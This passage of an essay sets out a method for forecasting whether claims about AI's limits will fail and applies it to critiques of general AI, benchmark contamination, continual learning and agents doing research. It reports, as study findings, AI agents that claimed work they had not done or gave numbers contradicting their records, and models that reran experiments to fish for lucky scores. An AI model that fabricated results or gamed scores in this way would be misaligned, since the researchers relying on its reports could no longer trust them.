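1. *Classify the claim.* An argument may contain several claims, which need separate treatment. A meaning claim gets no probability, because no event will settle it.
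2. *State a test and a date.* Name the task, the human standard and the result that would refute the claim, then set a deadline. Sceptics can do this themselves. Bakshi attached to each of his five predictions a family of benchmarks and the result that would disconfirm it.
3. *Start from the base rate for that kind of claim.* Since 2012 substrate and body claims have failed at 7.9 per cent a year and method claims at 8.2 per cent, so the kind makes almost no difference. Merging claims about the same task lowers the overall rate to 6.1 per cent a year, or 27 per cent over five years.
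4. *Ask why similar claims failed or held.* The most useful questions are whether the argument still works for a program that learns, and whether enough examples of the skill exist.
5. *Adjust for the current pace and for effort.* Look at how fast scores are rising on the nearest test and who is trying to raise them. The rate since 2012 already reflects a fast period, so only what is unusual about this task should count.
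6. *Write down a probability and what would change it.*

To adjust the probability, a forecaster can convert it to odds. A 27 per cent chance that a claim will fail means odds of 27 to 73. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster estimates how many times likelier it would be if the claim were going to fail by the deadline than if it were going to survive, and multiplies the first number by that factor. Suppose somebody claims that within five years no robot will reliably hang up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, and a laboratory then shows a robot doing this in half its attempts. If that result is three times as likely when the claim is going to fail, the odds become 81 to 73, and the new probability is 81 ÷ (81 + 73), or 53 per cent.

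The factor of three is a judgement, and a factor of two would give 43 per cent. But stating it gives critics a definite number to dispute. Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a factor of one and changes nothing. Two tests that improved because of the same new model should count as one piece of evidence.

### Complex systems and the limits of mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend their 2022 book's thesis that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They say their argument is about models, not computing speed or hardware. Computers run algorithms, which carry out mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, is never in equilibrium, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. In their view, mathematics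 can describe such systems only partly and roughly. They allow that language models capture some of what people do, such as mostly correct syntax. But they hold that conversation and adaptation to new situations need the whole system, and they point out that intoxication or illness in one part of the brain is enough to impair thinking.

The formal part of the argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time for one case equals the average over many cases. Landgrebe and Smith's example of a non-ergodic process is a bet taken from Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, money grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05 a round. A single player who keeps betting wins about as often as they lose, so their money is typically multiplied by √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95, each round.

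After two rounds, a player who began with £100 has £225, £90, £90 or £36, depending on the order of wins and losses. The average is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about £13,000 and the typical player has about 50 pence. The average is therefore a very poor prediction of what will happen to one player.

Machine learning relies on averages too. Training reduces a network's average error on a set of examples, and engineers expect the error to stay small in use. That expectation is justified only if new cases come from the same source as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not cover, so nobody can collect an adequate sample of human intelligence.

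The bet is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code can calculate both averages and the spread of results, so it does not support Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion. They accept that the bet can be calculated, but say the example does not generalise because the bet has a recurring pattern and real complex systems lack one. They therefore need a much stronger premise, that human life has no patterns a program could use. But language has many such patterns, since language models would not work without them.

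They also treat "no guarantee" as if it meant "impossible". If the world changes, low training error does not guarantee good performance, but performance may still be good. A driver who learned in Arizona may or may not cope with snow.

Landgrebe and Smith also write that people respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But a brain, too, has only the past to draw on, through its own experience and whatever natural selection built into it. If nothing formed by the past could handle a changing world, brains could not handle it either. Landgrebe and Smith describe themselves as strict materialists, so they cannot attribute the ability to a soul. They can say that nobody is able to model a brain, which may well be true, but natural selection produced brains without a model of one, and engineers do not need one to train a network.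 Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is a huge implicit model and must also leave out most of the system. Leaving things out would matter if the network had to reproduce a whole human being, but it only has to do what people can do.

Other critics have objected that any physical system can in principle be simulated. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could simulate every finite physical system, including the brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings they exchange energy with. Nobody can obtain these. This is a good answer to anyone who plans to build AI by copying a brain particle by particle, but AI companies don't build their systems that way. Dreyfus made the same objection in 1965,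 and it did not apply to trained networks.

They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one course of events and could not predict an open environment. No brain can predict its environment in that sense either, and a program that did whatever one particular person would do would be as intelligent as that person. The objection commits what Papert called the superhuman human fallacy, which is to require a machine to do something no human can do.

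Their argument is stronger on the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. As they say, the theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, so it is a mistake to cite it as proof that general AI is coming.

### Whether the benchmarks are sound

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that rising benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability, partly because test questions or their answers can get into the training data, a problem called *contamination*. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. The best systems were scoring near 80 per cent on a checked subset when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models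 from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored about 23 per cent on a newer version that includes private code, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks were deliberately longer and harder.

Many of the flawed tests identified in the audit rejected correct solutions, which makes a score too low, whereas memorised answers make it too high.

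There are other reasons to be cautious about benchmark scores. In multiple-choice tests, some commercial models could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method detects such contamination reliably in all circumstances. Models that grade other models favour long answers. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two anonymous replies, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best. All of this fits Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

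A forecaster should discount scores on old public tests accordingly. But the training data cannot have contained the proofs that AI systems found in 2026, because nobody had written them before. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that a bad benchmark cannot show that machines lack an ability, and that the audits do not support their own impossibility thesis.

A forecaster weighing that thesis first has to classify it. Although Landgrebe and Smith say that hardware is not the point, they rule out every computer and exempt brains, so theirs is a substrate claim, as Kasparov's was. As a test, they predict that on constantly renewed data that nobody can optimise for, machines will fail to "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". Read literally, that prediction has already failed, because most long messages people type to chatbots are new and chatbots cope with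 them.

A fairer reading is that machines will fail at new *kinds* of task. The third version of ARC, a set of games, offers some support for this, since the best model scored almost nothing when the games came out. Within six months, though, GPT-6 Astra had nearly mastered them. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that developers had by then prepared for games of that type, but Astra still had to work out rules that were new to it.

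The full thesis has no date, so the forecaster has to borrow one. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance, or odds of 80 to 20, that general AI would exist before 2100. Somebody would probably have written a paper like this one whether or not general AI were possible, as people wrote such papers about conversation. Several steps in its argument have gaps, so multiplying the odds by 0.8 seems generous to it. That gives odds of 64 to 20, or a 76 per cent chance of general AI before 2100. The thesis would deserve more weight if, years from now, models still scored close to zero on the first day of every new kind of test that ordinary people find manageable. First-day scores near the human level would count heavily against it.

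### Learning on the job and from a few examples

A new employee gets better at the job week by week, but a company normally stops changing a language model's weights once training ends, so the same network answers an office's first question and its thousandth. The model can still use whatever is in its prompt, including notes from earlier sessions. Further training on new material is risky because the same weights serve many skills, and changing them for one can damage others. Researchers call this damage *catastrophic forgetting*.

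Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks this is a basic fault in today's AI. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue for the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is only an approximation that it has to keep updating. Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

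He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with an algorithm that he and his colleagues developed, so his claim about networks that stop learning is a method claim. Some people go further and say that only a brain can keep learning, which is a substrate claim. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not support that claim, and two of the people who press the criticism hardest have a company that depends on it being false.

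Learning from a few examples and learning on the job need separate entries, since the evidence on the two has diverged. By 2020 GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Astra needed fewer actions than the human reference on nearly every level of the ARC games. If the standard is an ordinary adult facing a short puzzle or game, the claim that machines need far more examples has *failed*. Defenders can fairly point out that these systems had an enormous amount of training first, and the claim that machines need much more language than a child does still stands.

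AI systems have done worse on tests of learning on the job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from experience, separately from what they could already do. The agents often inferred too much from the latest case or failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems with special memory software did worse than models that kept the earlier material in the prompt.

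*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which more than 50 specialists helped to build, gives an agent professional tasks made up of five assignments, each of which it must pass to unlock the next. The best system passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Those figures partly reflect how hard the work is. The gain from feedback and revision measures learning more directly, and the median gain was only 5.3 percentage points.

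Agents can still improve a little with fixed weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a Mistral model passed 6.4 per cent of tasks without memory, 10.3 per cent when it could store its own experience and 17.0 per cent when it learned from instruction, though it retained solutions better when they came from experience. It passed 28.9 per cent when it could read knowledge that a stronger model had stored, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in working out what was worth remembering.

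*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared ways of keeping a model up to date. Rewriting the prompt adapted the model quickly to each new stage but hurt performance on later tasks. Reinforcement learning, which, unlike prompt rewriting, changes the model's weights, worked best when facts changed, but noisy rewards made it less effective. No method was best for every kind of change, so a single one may not be enough.

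The claim that machines learn on the job much less well than people is therefore *standing so far*. A fair test would be whether, by the end of 2031, an agent placed in ten office jobs for three months each, with the feedback a new employee gets, improves as much as the median newcomer. Whoever sets the test has to decide beforehand whether to count improvement that comes from central retraining. A company could retrain its model every month on records from thousands of workplaces, so that each office's copy improved although no copy learned anything by itself. Counting that as success seems right if the question is about job performance, but wrong if it is about how the learning happens.

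The base rate puts the chance that the claim fails at 27 per cent. Failure looks more likely than that because an objection to frozen weights does not apply to a program that keeps learning, employers can record as much work as they like, and well-funded groups are trying. But the gains so far are small, and a three-month trial is slow to run and hard to score. Doubling the odds seems about right, which raises the chance to 43 per cent. The estimate should be much higher if agents gained 20 points from feedback on a new exam, and lower if overall scores kept rising for two years while that gain stayed near five points.

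### Checkable tasks and open-ended ones

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where people can easily verify success and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. They also doubt the model of progress behind most forecasts of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates AI research.

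The main evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* comes from an experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing for experiments to find an answer and write its own paper. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers, giving one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1, both clear rejections.

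The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the researchers had taken, but discarded these ideas after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. Their own automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

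Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, and that graders who know a machine wrote a paper may be harsh or may prefer their own approach. But anonymous peer review is not obviously better. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one experiment with another company's model and software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

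Other tests gave similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes 135 follow-up papers that nine AI agents wrote for scientists at US national laboratories. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work that the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its records. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing and about 77 per cent for other researchers.

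Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The better attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. One wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

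The best evidence on the other side is *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), in which a model designed experiments and a separate program ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing, and the models' advantage by this measure had been doubling about every three months. That is a real success at a part of research that people call taste. But each of the eight tasks came with a score, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to judge whether they had properly answered the question, and they judged badly.

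The division is also less clear than it looks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its agents finish 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours by themselves, yet fail 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs its models. People can test such software, so difficulty and length must matter as well as checkability. A LessWrong post, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, reports a test of 12 models from a three-year span on one research task. The early attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked uncheckable, but finer measurement showed steady progress.

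This affects the word "growing" more than the word "chasm". Two rejected papers from one summer show that there was a gap, but showing that it is growing would take measurements at several dates. Owen and Bye also found a wide gap, but still called progress exceptionally fast. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, which is the right way to find out whether the gap is growing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on Kapoor and Narayanan's blog, AI as Normal Technology, calls the findings tentative and leaves open whether the weakness will hold back AI progress.

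If it does, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up. Suppose AI makes half of all research work 100 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.505 of what it was, so research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90 per cent of the work by the same factor, research goes about nine times as fast. Forecasts of explosive progress therefore depend heavily on how much of the work stays slow.

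Kapoor and colleagues describe what present systems do badly and expect improvement. They don't claim that only biological brains could do these things, so a record of failed predictions about what computers could *never* do has little bearing on their argument. The record even gives them some support, since computers succeeded at chess, Go, image labelling and formal proof, which all have clear measures of success. But machines also learned from examples to converse and translate well, even though no program can mark a conversation or a translation with certainty.

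A forecaster can turn the sceptical view into a claim with a date. One such claim is that agents will not, by the end of 2028, write papers that the original researchers would accept on at least five of ten unpublished questions. At a failure rate of 6.1 per cent a year, the claim has a 12 per cent chance of failing within two years. Those odds, 12 to 88, are too low for a field where companies are spending heavily on exactly this problem and scores on neighbouring tests are rising fast. Multiplying them by four gives 48 to 88, or about 35 per cent. A single accepted paper would raise the figure only modestly, because an agent might get lucky once. A second round of shadow evaluations in which agents abandoned failing ideas and started again would raise it a good deal. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* gives a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement,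 as a condition for revising its wider view.

### Common errors

Many criticisms of particular AI methods have been correct, even though many impossibility claims have failed. People who know about those failures are tempted to dismiss every criticism of AI. Told that agents discard good ideas on flimsy evidence, they answer that sceptics used to say the same about chess, but sceptics made a different claim about chess. An engineer who dismissed the critics of exhaustive search in Go, for example, would have missed the need for trained networks. Ignoring Welleck's result could lead an employer to publish figures that an agent made up.

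The opposite error is to treat a claim as proved because it still stands. The 14 claims that failed in the count had stood for 35 years on average, and Jefferson's had stood for 76. At the rate before 2012, 0.7 per cent a year, a claim that machines would eventually refute had about a 78 per cent chance of lasting 35 years. A claim that could never fail would certainly last that long, so surviving 35 years raises the odds that a claim is true by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3. At the more recent rate of 6.1 per cent, a claim that machines would eventually refute has a 53 per cent chance of lasting ten years, so surviving that long raises the odds by a factor of about 1.9. Surviving ten years of well-funded attempts at refutation is therefore better evidence for a claim than surviving 35 years in which hardly anyone tries to refute it.
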